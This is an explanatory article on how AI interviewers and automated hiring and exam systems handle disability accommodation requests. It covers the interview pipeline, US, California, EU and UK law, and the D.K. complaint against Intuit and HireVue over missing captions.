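# How AI Interviewers and Assessment Systems Should Handle Disability Accommodation Requests

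## Accommodations and how automated assessments work

Employers, universities and licensing bodies use software to interview, test and supervise people. Some of that software works less well for disabled people, or cannot respond when they ask for a change. An accommodation is a change to how an assessment runs that lets a disabled person show the ability being assessed. In the United Kingdom the usual term is reasonable adjustment. Many countries legally require employers to make such changes, within limits.

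Captions, for example, show the interviewer's speech as text so that a deaf candidate can read the questions. Extra time helps a blind candidate who uses a screen reader (software that reads on-screen text aloud) finish a test. A candidate who cannot use a telephone may need another format, such as typing answers to the questions that other candidates hear on a call. The questions and the standard for a good answer stay the same in all these cases.

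A person's functional need is what they need in order to take part, such as questions in writing, and it is separate from their diagnosis. A deaf candidate and a candidate with a concussion may both want written questions, while one deaf candidate may want captions and another a sign language interpreter. Even a visible disability does not show what the person needs. In *Accommodation Discrimination* (2023), a law review article on workplaces and universities, Katherine Macfarlane imagines a teacher who uses a wheelchair and whose hands hurt after hours of writing on a whiteboard. Colleagues can see the wheelchair, but they learn about the pain, and the midday break that would relieve it, only if the teacher asks for the break.

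### What a score measures

Susan Scott-Parker, the founder of business disability international, argues that a standard hiring process will always put some disabled people at a disadvantage, so recruiters have to adjust it at every stage. In *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026), a guest commentary for the Institute for Human Rights and Business, she rejects the claim, often made by companies that sell hiring software, that identical treatment protects against bias. In one hypothetical example, a candidate's stutter carries an answer fifteen seconds past the limit of a video interview, and the algorithm discards the application.

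The construct of an assessment is the ability or trait that its designers want to measure. Suppose an employer sets a test of 40 reasoning questions with a limit of 20 minutes, and the construct is accuracy of reasoning. Ana gets 90% of the questions she reaches right and spends 30 seconds on each. Ben is exactly as accurate, but he listens to the questions through a screen reader, which adds 10 seconds to each one. Carl works at Ana's speed and gets 75% right. The number of correct answers is accuracy multiplied by the number of questions reached:

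| Candidate | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Questions reached in 20 minutes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| Ben | 90% | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| Carl | 75% | 30 | 40 | 30 |

With a pass mark of 30, Carl passes and Ben fails, although Ben reasons better. Ben scores nine marks lower than Ana entirely because of his screen reader. Another 6 minutes and 40 seconds would let him reach all 40 questions and score 36, the same as Ana. The extra time would not help Ana or Carl, who have already finished.

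Speed sometimes matters for a job. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, has to take in information quickly, so a test for that job may rightly measure speed. Extra time would then hide part of what the employer needs to know, though the employer would still have to check whether reading speed on the test resembles speed on the job. Judging a request for extra time therefore requires knowing what the test is for.

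Interviews make the question harder because they mix so many abilities together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an automated conversation can run fluently and still reward a communication style unrelated to job performance. Fluent speech is plausibly part of the construct for a call-center job but much harder to justify for a warehouse job. Some scores also change for reasons that no employer could defend. IHRB recounts an experiment in which the German broadcaster BR had one woman take a one-minute video interview in different outfits. Wearing glasses lowered her score on a personality profile by 10 points, and wearing a headscarf raised it by 20.

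### How widely employers use AI interviews

An AI interviewer is software that asks candidates questions and collects their answers, live or recorded. *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article from SHRM, a US-based association of human resources professionals, describes products that work by chat, voice or video. Adoption has been strongest where recruiters face hundreds or thousands of applicants at once, as in frontline and campus hiring.

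The highest recent figure for employers comes from Greenhouse, which sells hiring software. It polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in Australia, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either used them or planned to start within a year. Greenhouse also found that 47% of UK job seekers had been through an AI interview, according to The Global Recruiter's *AI Job Interviews Prove Unpopular* (2026).

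Professional bodies report lower numbers, though most of these cover all uses of AI in recruitment, not just interviews. SHRM surveyed human resources professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. That includes sorting résumés and scheduling, so the share using AI interviewers must have been smaller. The CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, reports that 44% of organizations use AI in recruitment, again without separating out interviews. ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025) found that, among UK employers of students and graduates, AI alone ran 15% of game-based assessments and 8% of other psychometric tests, while people ran nearly all in-person interviews.

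A year of fast growth and a different mix of countries could explain part of the gap between 27% and 52%. The rest is probably due to who answers a poll from a hiring-software company. AI interviews now seem common in high-volume hiring, but these figures are too uncertain to support an exact share.

### An automated interview, step by step

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment company filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. In the newest version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less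 productive. These results are averages, which can rise even when a small group, such as people who find telephone calls difficult, does worse.

The process begins with an invitation, which in the Philippine study went out by telephone, text message and email. A company that only telephones will miss many deaf candidates. Websites can also be a barrier. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) cites a finding that 97% of home pages violate the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making sites usable by disabled people. The best time to request an accommodation is when the invitation arrives, because scoring has not started, but this only works if the invitation names a contact and someone reads the replies. In the hiring experiments of *Better Together* (2025), only about a quarter of invited applicants completed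 an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. When so many drop out, an employer may not notice that some candidates left because they could not open the page, not because they lost interest.

Next the system delivers its questions. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a telephone survey system with the three main parts of a voice interviewer. Speech recognition turns the person's words into text, a large language model works out a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. A voice-only call shuts out a candidate who cannot hear it. A live system can at least receive a request at this stage, because the candidate can ask for the question in writing, but the response depends on the system's design. Jabarian and Henkel note that AI interviewers need guardrails to keep them on topic, and a system with tight guardrails could treat the request as a digression and repeat the question aloud.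 The interview guide in their study also left applicants' own questions until near the end of the call, which is late for someone who needed a different format from the start.

In some interviews, applicants record their answers and submit them through an online platform without interacting with an interviewer. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) study these asynchronous interviews in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. A countdown can end an answer early, and a blind candidate may have no way to check the camera's view. If a candidate asks for help during the recording, the request becomes part of the answer, and perhaps nobody hears it until the employer has moved ahead with hiring.

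The system then transcribes the speech. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, count errors in real-time transcription among the limits of AI voice interviewers, and later sections give results for deaf speakers and people who stutter. The standard measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. If a candidate says "I need the questions in writing please" and the transcript reads "So I read the questions writing please", there is one insertion ("so"), one substitution ("read" for "need") and one deletion ("in"). That is three errors in seven spoken words, a rate of about 43%. The formula weights all errors equally, but the extra "so" is harmless, while "read" for "need" turns a request into a remark that calls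 for no action. A transcript with a low overall error rate can therefore still lose the few words that matter most.

A live voice system also has to detect when the speaker has finished, which is called end-of-turn detection. The research interviewer in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) treated any silence longer than four seconds as the end of an answer. A person who stutters may pause for longer than that in the middle of a word, and someone who types into a speech device may need much longer. The system then moves on with an incomplete answer or request. Designers have a reason to keep the limit short, since slow replies disrupt the conversation for everyone else. A button that candidates press when they finish avoids the problem for those who can use it.

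What remains of the answers goes to a scorer, the model or rule that turns answers or behavior into a score, ranking or recommendation. In the Philippine study, recruiters did the scoring themselves, rating each interview on a three-point scale that considered customer service experience, English, salary expectations and the risk that the applicant would soon quit. Other companies automate more of this work. HR Dive, reporting on a survey of nearly 1,400 full-time workers, describes employers that use AI to analyze candidates' language, assess their tone and collect facial recognition data. Errors from earlier steps look like the candidate's own at this stage, because an answer that was cut off seems thin and a garbled one seems confused. If the scorer processes the whole transcript, a request to repeat the question may count as a poor reply. The scorer's input may also include a disclosure,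 meaning anything the candidate has said about having a disability.

Finally, the employer gets a report. Recruiters in the Philippine study had the transcript, the audio and the result of a separate written test, so they could hear when a call had gone wrong. The voice agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases, and another 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Recruiters who see only a score and a summary cannot check for such problems, and SHRM warns that hiring managers may come to treat AI summaries as decisions. Greenhouse sensibly advises employers to have a recruiter review AI scores before anyone advances or is rejected. The reviewer also needs to know whether the candidate asked for an accommodation and received it, though a review cannot recover answers the candidate had no chance to give.

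### Options, requests and guesses

A system can come to treat candidates differently in several ways, and the distinction matters. With the four-second silence limit, for example, the employer could put a setting on the first screen that lets any candidate choose a longer pause. This is a universal option, and nobody has to explain why they use it. The employer could instead keep the limit at four seconds until a candidate asks for more time and the employer agrees, which makes the longer pause an accommodation given on request. Or the software could analyze the candidate's speech, classify the person as probably having a stutter, and lengthen the pause automatically, in which case the system has inferred a disability from behavior.

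Universal options already exist in research systems. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a project for evaluating AI interviewers, showed its questions on screen and let participants hear them read aloud as well. The Philippine company let one group of applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer, and 78% chose the AI. An applicant in that group who found automated calls difficult could choose a human without mentioning a disability. But such options cover only the needs that a designer anticipated.

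The candidate has to ask for everything else. An accommodation request is anything a person says or writes that asks for such a change, even if it doesn't name a disability or use the word "accommodation". Macfarlane points out that the law treats the request as the start of the process, but for the disabled person it starts earlier, with deciding whether to disclose and then how and when to ask. By the time an AI interviewer receives a request, the candidate may have been weighing it for days. To respond, the employer needs to know the candidate's functional need, but often doesn't need the diagnosis.

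Inferring a disability from a candidate's behavior spares them the trouble of asking for an accommodation. But a six-second silence may come from a stutter, a bad connection or a hard question, and a wrong guess attributes a health condition to someone who does not have it. Even a correct guess is little help in deciding what to do, because people with the same condition need different things, and it may reveal what the candidate had chosen to keep private. Often an AI interviewer can help without guessing, for example by telling every candidate who falls silent that there is no hurry, and continuing to listen.

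## What the law requires of automated assessments

The law limits what an employer may ask to find out why a candidate fell silent. In the United States, the main limits come from the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a 1990 civil rights law. Its employment rules cover employers with 15 or more employees, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces them. The rules apply to any test or interview, including one that software conducts.

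Under the ADA, a disability is a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, speaking or concentrating. The EEOC explained in its main guidance on hiring software, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), that the condition need not be permanent or severe. A condition with symptoms that come and go counts if it is substantially limiting when active. The EEOC has since removed the guidance from its website, but it remains a detailed official account of how the ADA applies to automated tests.

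### What the ADA requires of employers

An employer must make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known limitations unless that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. Because the limitations must be known, the applicant usually has to raise the issue first. The EEOC gave the example of a person with limited use of their hands who faces a timed knowledge test on a keyboard. The employer would have to offer an accessible version, perhaps with spoken answers. If no accessible version is possible, the employer has to consider a different test of the same knowledge, but it never has to lower its standards for the work itself.

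A more specific clause protects applicants whose disability affects their sensory, manual or speaking skills. Employers must choose and give tests so that the results reflect the ability being tested and not the affected skills, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. This is Ben's complaint, since he lost nine marks on a reasoning test because he used a screen reader.

The ADA also bars tests that screen out disabled people without justification. Screen-out happens when a disability lowers someone's performance on a selection criterion, or stops them from meeting it, and they lose a job opportunity as a result. To defend the criterion, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that a reasonable accommodation would not solve the problem. One of the EEOC's examples is a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, including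 an applicant who stopped working for medical treatment. A good procedure for accommodation requests would not have helped this applicant, who had no reason to think the test needed changing.

Vendors often check their software for bias by comparing the average scores of different groups, such as men and women. The EEOC warned that this cannot rule out screen-out, because each disability is different and one disabled person may do badly even if others do well. For example, an employer might require a score of 90% on a video game that measures memory. The game may be accurate for most people but still reject a blind applicant with an excellent memory because they cannot see the screen.

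Before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, and may not require a medical examination. It may ask whether the applicant can do the tasks of the job. The EEOC counts a question as disability-related if it is likely to elicit information about a disability. The ban also protects applicants who have no disability. A personality test may ask whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic", even though the answer might have some link to mental health. But if a person with depression answers no and is not hired as a result, the employer may have broken the screen-out rule. After a conditional offer, the employer may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take one.

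Employers must keep the medical information they obtain through an accommodation request confidential and store it apart from the personnel file. This is hard to do when an AI interviewer puts everything a candidate says into one transcript for recruiters. The rule also does not cover every disclosure. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a federal appeals court held that it did not protect what a worker had told his employer about his migraines, because the employer had only asked a general question about his absence. A candidate who mentions a condition in passing may therefore have less protection than one who makes a formal request.

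### What counts as a request, and what follows

According to the EEOC, applicants can request an accommodation by telling the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower their result. They do not have to mention the ADA or use the phrase "reasonable accommodation". They can also make the request after a poor score, and the agency advised employers to train staff to handle requests to retake a test in another format.

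If a candidate says only "could you put the questions on the screen?", an employer would be wise to treat this as an accommodation request, even though it could argue that its legal duty has not yet begun because the candidate has not mentioned a medical condition. The candidate may well be deaf, and treating the remark as a request takes very little effort.

An employer usually remains responsible for accommodations when it hires a vendor to run its tests. If an applicant tells the vendor that a medical condition is making the test difficult, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably liable even if it never heard about the problem. The EEOC therefore advised employers to have vendors forward every request promptly, or to require vendors by contract to provide accommodations. An AI interviewer that receives such a message and moves on to the next question exposes the employer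 to the same risk of liability.

A request starts what the EEOC's regulations call an informal, interactive process, in which the employer and the applicant identify the obstacle and work out how to remove it. Suppose a candidate for a stockroom job is invited to an automated telephone interview and replies that a hearing loss stops her from following recorded voices. The employer first has to identify what the call should assess, such as knowledge of stock control. It then asks what would help, and she suggests typed questions. The employer may offer a captioned video call with a recruiter instead. If both options would work, the employer can choose between them, though it should give weight to her preference.

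If the disability or the need for accommodation is not obvious, the employer may ask for reasonable medical documentation, even before a job offer. It cannot use the request to collect the applicant's medical history. It also has to respond promptly. Delay is especially harmful in hiring because the employer may fill the job while the applicant waits.

### Universities and licensing exams

Other parts of the ADA cover education and professional exams. Title II applies to public universities and state licensing boards, and Title III to most private universities and testing companies. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act places similar duties on institutions that receive federal money. All of these organizations must adapt their policies when a disabled student or candidate needs it, unless the change would fundamentally alter the program or exam.

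The most specific duties apply to private bodies that offer exams for admission, licensing or professional certification. Under Justice Department regulations, these bodies must select and administer exams to "best ensure" that the results reflect a candidate's aptitude or achievement rather than impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. They may request only documentation that is reasonable and relevant to the change requested. They must also respond in good time and give considerable weight to accommodations the candidate has received in similar situations. For example, a law graduate who had extra time throughout university should not have to prove the need from scratch for a licensing exam.

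The ban on disability questions before a job offer does not apply to exam bodies, since they are not hiring anyone. They can ask for a diagnosis as part of an accommodation request, and many do. An employer that copied an exam body's registration form and asked every applicant its disability questions would probably break the law.

### Federal guidance and enforcement since 2025

The EEOC's 2022 guidance explained existing duties and recommended ways to meet them, though it was never binding. It recommended, for example, telling applicants in advance what the software measures, how it does so, and which disabilities might lower the score. Without that information, people may not know that they need to ask for an accommodation. In one of the agency's examples, an employer rates productivity partly by keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates to a computer gets a poor rating, but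 could have asked for a different measure if the employer had explained the system.

The EEOC removed the guidance in January 2025, after the change of administration. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) records that the accompanying tip sheet for workers disappeared too. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's website still had a page on AI and the ADA on March 21, 2026, but that its links to both documents no longer worked. The ADA has not changed, and employers have the same duties as before.

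AI is not among the stated priorities of EEOC chair Andrea Lucas, according to National Law Review, although the agency's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028 still included it. The EEOC has continued to sue over accommodation, however. Littler, an employment law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, similar to the year before and part of a longer decline. Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year* describes the agency's focus on accommodation duties under the ADA, along with pregnancy and religious discrimination.

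One example is a lawsuit that the EEOC filed against the delivery company UPS on September 30, 2026. According to the complaint, as summarized in *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter* (Romero, 2026), a deaf man received a conditional offer to load packages and asked for a sign language interpreter at his orientation. UPS had him fill in a request form, then told him not to come on the planned date. When he asked again, UPS invited him for the next day, but no interpreter was there and UPS sent him away. A week later, the company told him the positions were gone. No court has ruled on these allegations, and they do not involve AI. But an automated system could easily produce the same sequence of events if it collected requests that no person was responsible for answering.

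The administration has also turned against disparate-impact liability, which holds employers responsible for practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on the subject. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the AI guidance, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that traditional civil rights law is one of the few tools for holding users of automated hiring systems accountable.

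The direct effect on disability cases may be limited. As the EEOC noted in 2022, the federal guidelines on employee selection do not apply to disability discrimination, and the ADA itself bans screening out disabled people. Applicants can still sue, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 if a state or local law also covers the matter. Derek Mobley's case against the software company Workday, for example, includes a disability claim.

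### California's rules for automated decisions

California has written many of these duties into rules specifically for software. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025 and cover employers with five or more workers. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The definition includes tests based on puzzles or games, and software that analyzes voice, word choice or facial expression in online interviews.

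Suppose a California warehouse company uses a voice interviewer that scores tone, and an applicant says that a medical condition affects her voice. Under the rules, a system that analyzes tone of voice may discriminate against disabled people, and the employer "may need to provide reasonable accommodation" to avoid this. The company could let her type her answers or speak to a recruiter who disregards tone. If it refuses and the tone score screens her out, the company must show that the score is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That defense would fail if a less discriminatory test served the company's purpose equally well. The applicant does not need statistics about other disabled people to make her case.

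If no change to a test is suitable, an applicant may need an individualized assessment. The software's output does not count as one unless the employer adds a further process. The employer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that the system had already assessed each candidate individually.

The Council also extended the ban on medical examinations before a job offer to automated systems. Even a puzzle or a game counts as an examination or inquiry if it would probably reveal an applicant's disability. An employer may not give such a test to any applicant before a job offer, even with an accommodation.

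The rules do less to ensure that applicants can request accommodation. Software that ranks or screens applicants by their availability for work must let them request accommodation if it disadvantages a protected group. The provisions on automated tests and interviews have no such requirement, and their phrase "may need to" adds little to employers' existing duty to accommodate. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, judge the final rules less burdensome than the first draft.

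Employers must keep the data from automated systems for four years, including what applicants provide. If a company saves whole interview recordings, they could include a candidate's remarks about her health, which the company may also have to keep confidential. The simplest solution is to store accommodation requests separately from the start. Companies also have a reason to keep records of any bias testing, since whether they tested is relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

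### Colorado, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to use reasonable care when AI helped make important decisions, including hiring, and to carry out impact assessments. After one delay, it was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law centers on notice, an explanation after an unfavorable decision, and a chance to have a person review that decision. Human review could help a candidate whose accommodation request went unanswered, but only after the unfavorable decision. Both before and after the new law takes effect, candidates in Colorado depend on disability discrimination law for the accommodation itself.

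The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide admissions, grade students or monitor exams for cheating. Companies that build these systems must meet EU accessibility requirements. Organizations that use them must assign people to oversee them and must inform those affected. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027.

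The EU AI Act has banned inferring emotions in workplaces and education since February 2, 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. It covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to a tool that judges mood from typed answers. A voice interviewer that scored how nervous a candidate sounded would be illegal in the EU, but in California the employer might be able to justify it or offer an alternative. The delay to the AI Act does not affect the duty to accommodate individual applicants, which comes from the EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000.

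In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 requires employers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage. The act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. The employer cannot charge the applicant for the adjustment. The duty does not apply if the employer did not know, and could not reasonably have known, about the disability and the disadvantage. Universities must plan for disabled students in general before anyone asks. Bodies that award professional qualifications must also make adjustments, but they do not have to adjust the standard of competence itself.

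*Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017) applied the UK duty to an online test. Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer and asked to give short written answers to a multiple-choice test of judgment. The employer refused, and she scored 12 when the pass mark was 14. An employment tribunal ruled in her favor, and the appeal tribunal agreed. The employer was entitled to test her decision-making, but it could have done so through written answers. The ruling suggests that employers cannot insist on a format merely because a computer can mark it.

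### Responding to needs without asking for diagnoses

Employers must respond to disabled applicants' needs, but US law restricts the questions that would reveal those needs. Under the EEOC's guidance, an employer may describe the steps of an assessment to everyone and ask whether they will need an accommodation to complete it. For example, an employer may ask "The next stage is a spoken interview; do you need any changes to take part?" but not "Do you have a condition that affects your speech?" Similarly, UK employers generally may not ask about health before making an offer, but they may ask whether an applicant needs adjustments for an assessment.

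After a candidate requests an accommodation, the employer may ask a little more. California allows "limited inquiries" about the accommodation, and the ADA allows the employer to request reasonable documentation when the need is not obvious. Both rules cover the information the employer needs to decide on the request. If a candidate asks for typed questions because of a concussion, the employer can ask whether she also needs breaks from the screen. It has no reason to ask how the injury happened or whether she expects to recover.

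Conversational AI makes this limit harder to follow, because a good interviewer follows up on what people say. Suppose the software asks about a gap in employment and the candidate mentions medical treatment. "Tell me more about that" would be a natural response to most answers, but here it invites details of the candidate's health. The ADA's limits apply to what an employer's software asks, so the employer is responsible even if nobody wrote the question in advance. A safer system would ask about the candidate's skills instead.

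Software that detects disabilities from behavior creates a legal risk even if it asks no questions about them. The EEOC took the position in 2022 that employers may not use a tool that could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions before making a conditional offer. If a voice interviewer classified someone as having a stutter in order to give them longer pauses, that classification might therefore be an unlawful medical examination. Letting every candidate choose a longer pause avoids this problem.

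## A deaf employee's request for captions in a video interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other legal organizations filed a discrimination complaint against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, which sells video interview software. The organizations represent D.K., a deaf employee who sought a promotion at Intuit in 2024. D.K. told the company before her interview that she needed human captioning, and says she never received it.

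The ACLU filed its *Complaint of Discrimination* with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. It alleges disability discrimination, and also race discrimination because D.K. is Pawnee and speech recognition has performed worse for some non-white speakers. The complaint gives D.K.'s account, which no agency or court has publicly confirmed.

### D.K.'s account

D.K. uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent, which comes from not fully hearing one's own voice or other people's. She began seasonal work at Intuit in late 2019, answering customers' tax questions. In 2021 Intuit promoted her to a lead role supporting a team of about 400 tax associates. She received a bonus every year.

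According to the ACLU's complaint, Intuit used software in D.K.'s first year to check how closely employees followed their scripts on customer calls, and it marked her down for departing from a script she had followed. She and her manager concluded that the software was failing to recognize her accent. Her supervisors told her they could not measure the score more accurately, and Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat. If this account is right, Intuit knew four years before the promotion decision that at least one speech recognition system did not work for her.

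In 2023, D.K. joined Intuit's Accessibility Team. She told its chair that the HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The chair promised to look into it, but D.K. never heard of any action. This was Intuit's best chance to prevent the later problems. The company could have asked a deaf employee to try the interview, identified the parts without subtitles, and fixed them before the next round of hiring.

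D.K.'s manager encouraged her to apply for a job as a seasonal manager, and on June 21, 2024 Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The email warned that the questions would be timed and gave an address for technical support, but it did not mention accommodations. D.K. knew how to request one because she already worked at Intuit. An outside applicant might have written to technical support or given up, so naming a contact for accommodations would have mattered even more for them.

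D.K. asked for CART (communication access realtime translation), in which a trained captioner transcribes speech live. She did not ask for a sign language interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters could not handle complex tax concepts. She was also afraid to ask Intuit to waive the video interview, since the company had never offered this and she thought asking might hurt her chances. Captions would help her follow the questions, but she also had reason to worry about how software would process her answers, which her request did not address. Intuit might have learned about this concern by asking whether anything else about the interview would be difficult for her.

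Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles D.K. could turn on when the interview started. Accurate subtitles would have met her need, but she says the option wasn't there when she opened the interview. Someone at Intuit could have checked this in a few minutes by opening the same interview before replying.

The accounts from D.K.'s side differ slightly about the subtitles. The complaint says in one place that the subtitle option was missing and in another that "portions" of the audio had no subtitles. D.K. (2025), in *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*, also wrote that some of the content had no subtitles. Perhaps only some of the videos had built-in subtitles. That could also explain Intuit's reply, since an employee who had seen one subtitled video might have assumed the rest had them too.

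The interview was recorded, so D.K. had no interviewer to tell that the subtitles were missing. She turned on the Chrome browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes, especially with complicated words. The assessment took about three hours and included multiple-choice and essay questions, but most of it consisted of about a dozen video questions. Most of these described a management problem, such as an employee who arrives late. The ACLU's complaint does not say whether D.K. could have paused to report the missing subtitles. A button that stopped the clock and contacted a person would have let Intuit send her the questions in writing before she answered any of them.

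Intuit rejected D.K. by automated message on August 13. Six weeks later she received an email advising her to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening" in future interviews. Anyone who saw this advice next to her captioning request would have had good reason to ask whether she had been able to follow the questions. Intuit could then have offered her another interview, but by late September it may already have filled the jobs, so it would have been more useful to check before rejecting her.

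### How the companies replied

Both companies deny the allegations. An Intuit spokesperson told HR Dive they were "entirely without merit" and that the company provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint was based on a misunderstanding of the technology: "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment."

If Friedman is right, HireVue's software did not score D.K.'s answers, and a large part of the complaint fails. D.K.'s lawyers describe how HireVue's platform can transcribe and score answers but offer little evidence that it did so in this interview. D.K. believed the feedback came from an automated analysis because of the email's return address and generic wording, but both are weak evidence, since recruiters send generic emails too.

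Friedman's statement does not answer the complaint about captions, because D.K. would have had the same trouble following the questions whether software or a recruiter judged her answers. Neither company mentioned the missing captions in the comments HR Dive published. Intuit said it accommodates all candidates, which conflicts with D.K.'s account, but it did not say what it had provided her.

The two sides also disagree about what Intuit knew. In Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025), a press release from one of the organizations representing D.K., attorney Shelby Leighton argued that Intuit knew the technology was flawed. D.K.'s warning in 2023 supports this, at least about captions. Her low score on customer calls is less relevant because it came from different software.

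Records could settle much of this. Intuit's emails would show what D.K. asked for and how the company answered, and HireVue's settings for the interview would show which videos had subtitles and whether any scoring was turned on. D.K. requested her personnel file in October 2024, but according to the complaint, Intuit had shared only a few documents by March 2025.

The case appears to have no public outcome. Public Justice's web page about it, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists no finding, settlement or lawsuit. That absence is weak evidence about the merits, because federal law bars the EEOC from publicizing the charges it receives, and the agency may have closed its part of the case without an announcement.

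### Captions and access to the questions

For a recorded question, the most reliable captions are subtitles that somebody writes and checks in advance. A CART captioner works live but can use context to choose the right word. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) describes CART captions as highly accurate but expensive and hard to provide at scale. Browser captions are free and immediate, but nobody checks them.

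Automatic captions have improved a great deal, but *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites several studies in which they were not accurate enough to give deaf and hard-of-hearing readers full access to what people said. A deaf reader may have only the text, and so be unable to catch mistakes by listening as a hearing reader usually can.

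A small error in the captions can spoil an answer. Suppose the interviewer asks, "How would you coach an associate who can't explain depreciation?" and the captions show "can" instead of "can't". Only one word in ten is wrong, but the candidate may describe how to develop a talented employee instead of a struggling one. The answer could be fluent and sensible and still get a low score. To a recruiter who doesn't know about the captions, it would look as if the candidate had not been listening.

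This may be what happened to D.K., since the advice to listen actively and answer directly would fit someone who had misread some questions. But she felt confident about her answers at the time, and employers give the same advice to hearing candidates. Without the recording and the captions she saw, nobody can tell whether she misunderstood anything.

Intuit had an even simpler option than captions. The questions were recorded in advance, so the company or HireVue could have typed them out and displayed each one as its video played. D.K. would have seen each question at the same point in the interview as other applicants, so she would have had no extra time to prepare. CART is much more valuable in a live conversation, where nobody knows the next question.

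### Speech recognition and the scoring of answers

D.K.'s lawyers also allege that software may have transcribed her speech incorrectly. The ACLU's complaint describes a process in which one AI model interprets the transcript of an answer and another scores it against the skills needed for the job. In that process, a transcription error can lower the score. HireVue denies that this happened to D.K., but it is a risk wherever employers score transcripts.

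The complaint relies on a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope*. According to the complaint, several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting about half of their words wrong on average. That implies a word error rate of about 5% for other speakers.

General speech recognition is now very accurate. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) reports an error rate of around 4.4% for the best systems on standard test recordings, down from 20–30% for the leading systems of 2005. The best system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously, as they do in an interview. But these figures are a poor guide to accuracy for deaf speakers, whose voices are rare in the data developers use to train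 the systems.

In recent results, speech recognition accuracy varies widely among deaf speakers. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026), in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to give spoken commands to Amazon's Alexa. Alexa made no errors with ten of them. It understood nothing that two others said, and often did not respond when they said its name. The other eight had error rates between 0.61% and 30.91%. The group's average error rate is therefore between 12% and 21%, which does not describe the people at either extreme.

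Interview answers are probably harder to transcribe than these commands. Participants asked for simple things, such as changing the color of a light, and could repeat a command as often as they liked. The researchers also removed filler words and false starts before counting errors, because Alexa tends to ignore them. Interview answers are longer, their subjects are less predictable, and the candidate may have only one chance to record them.

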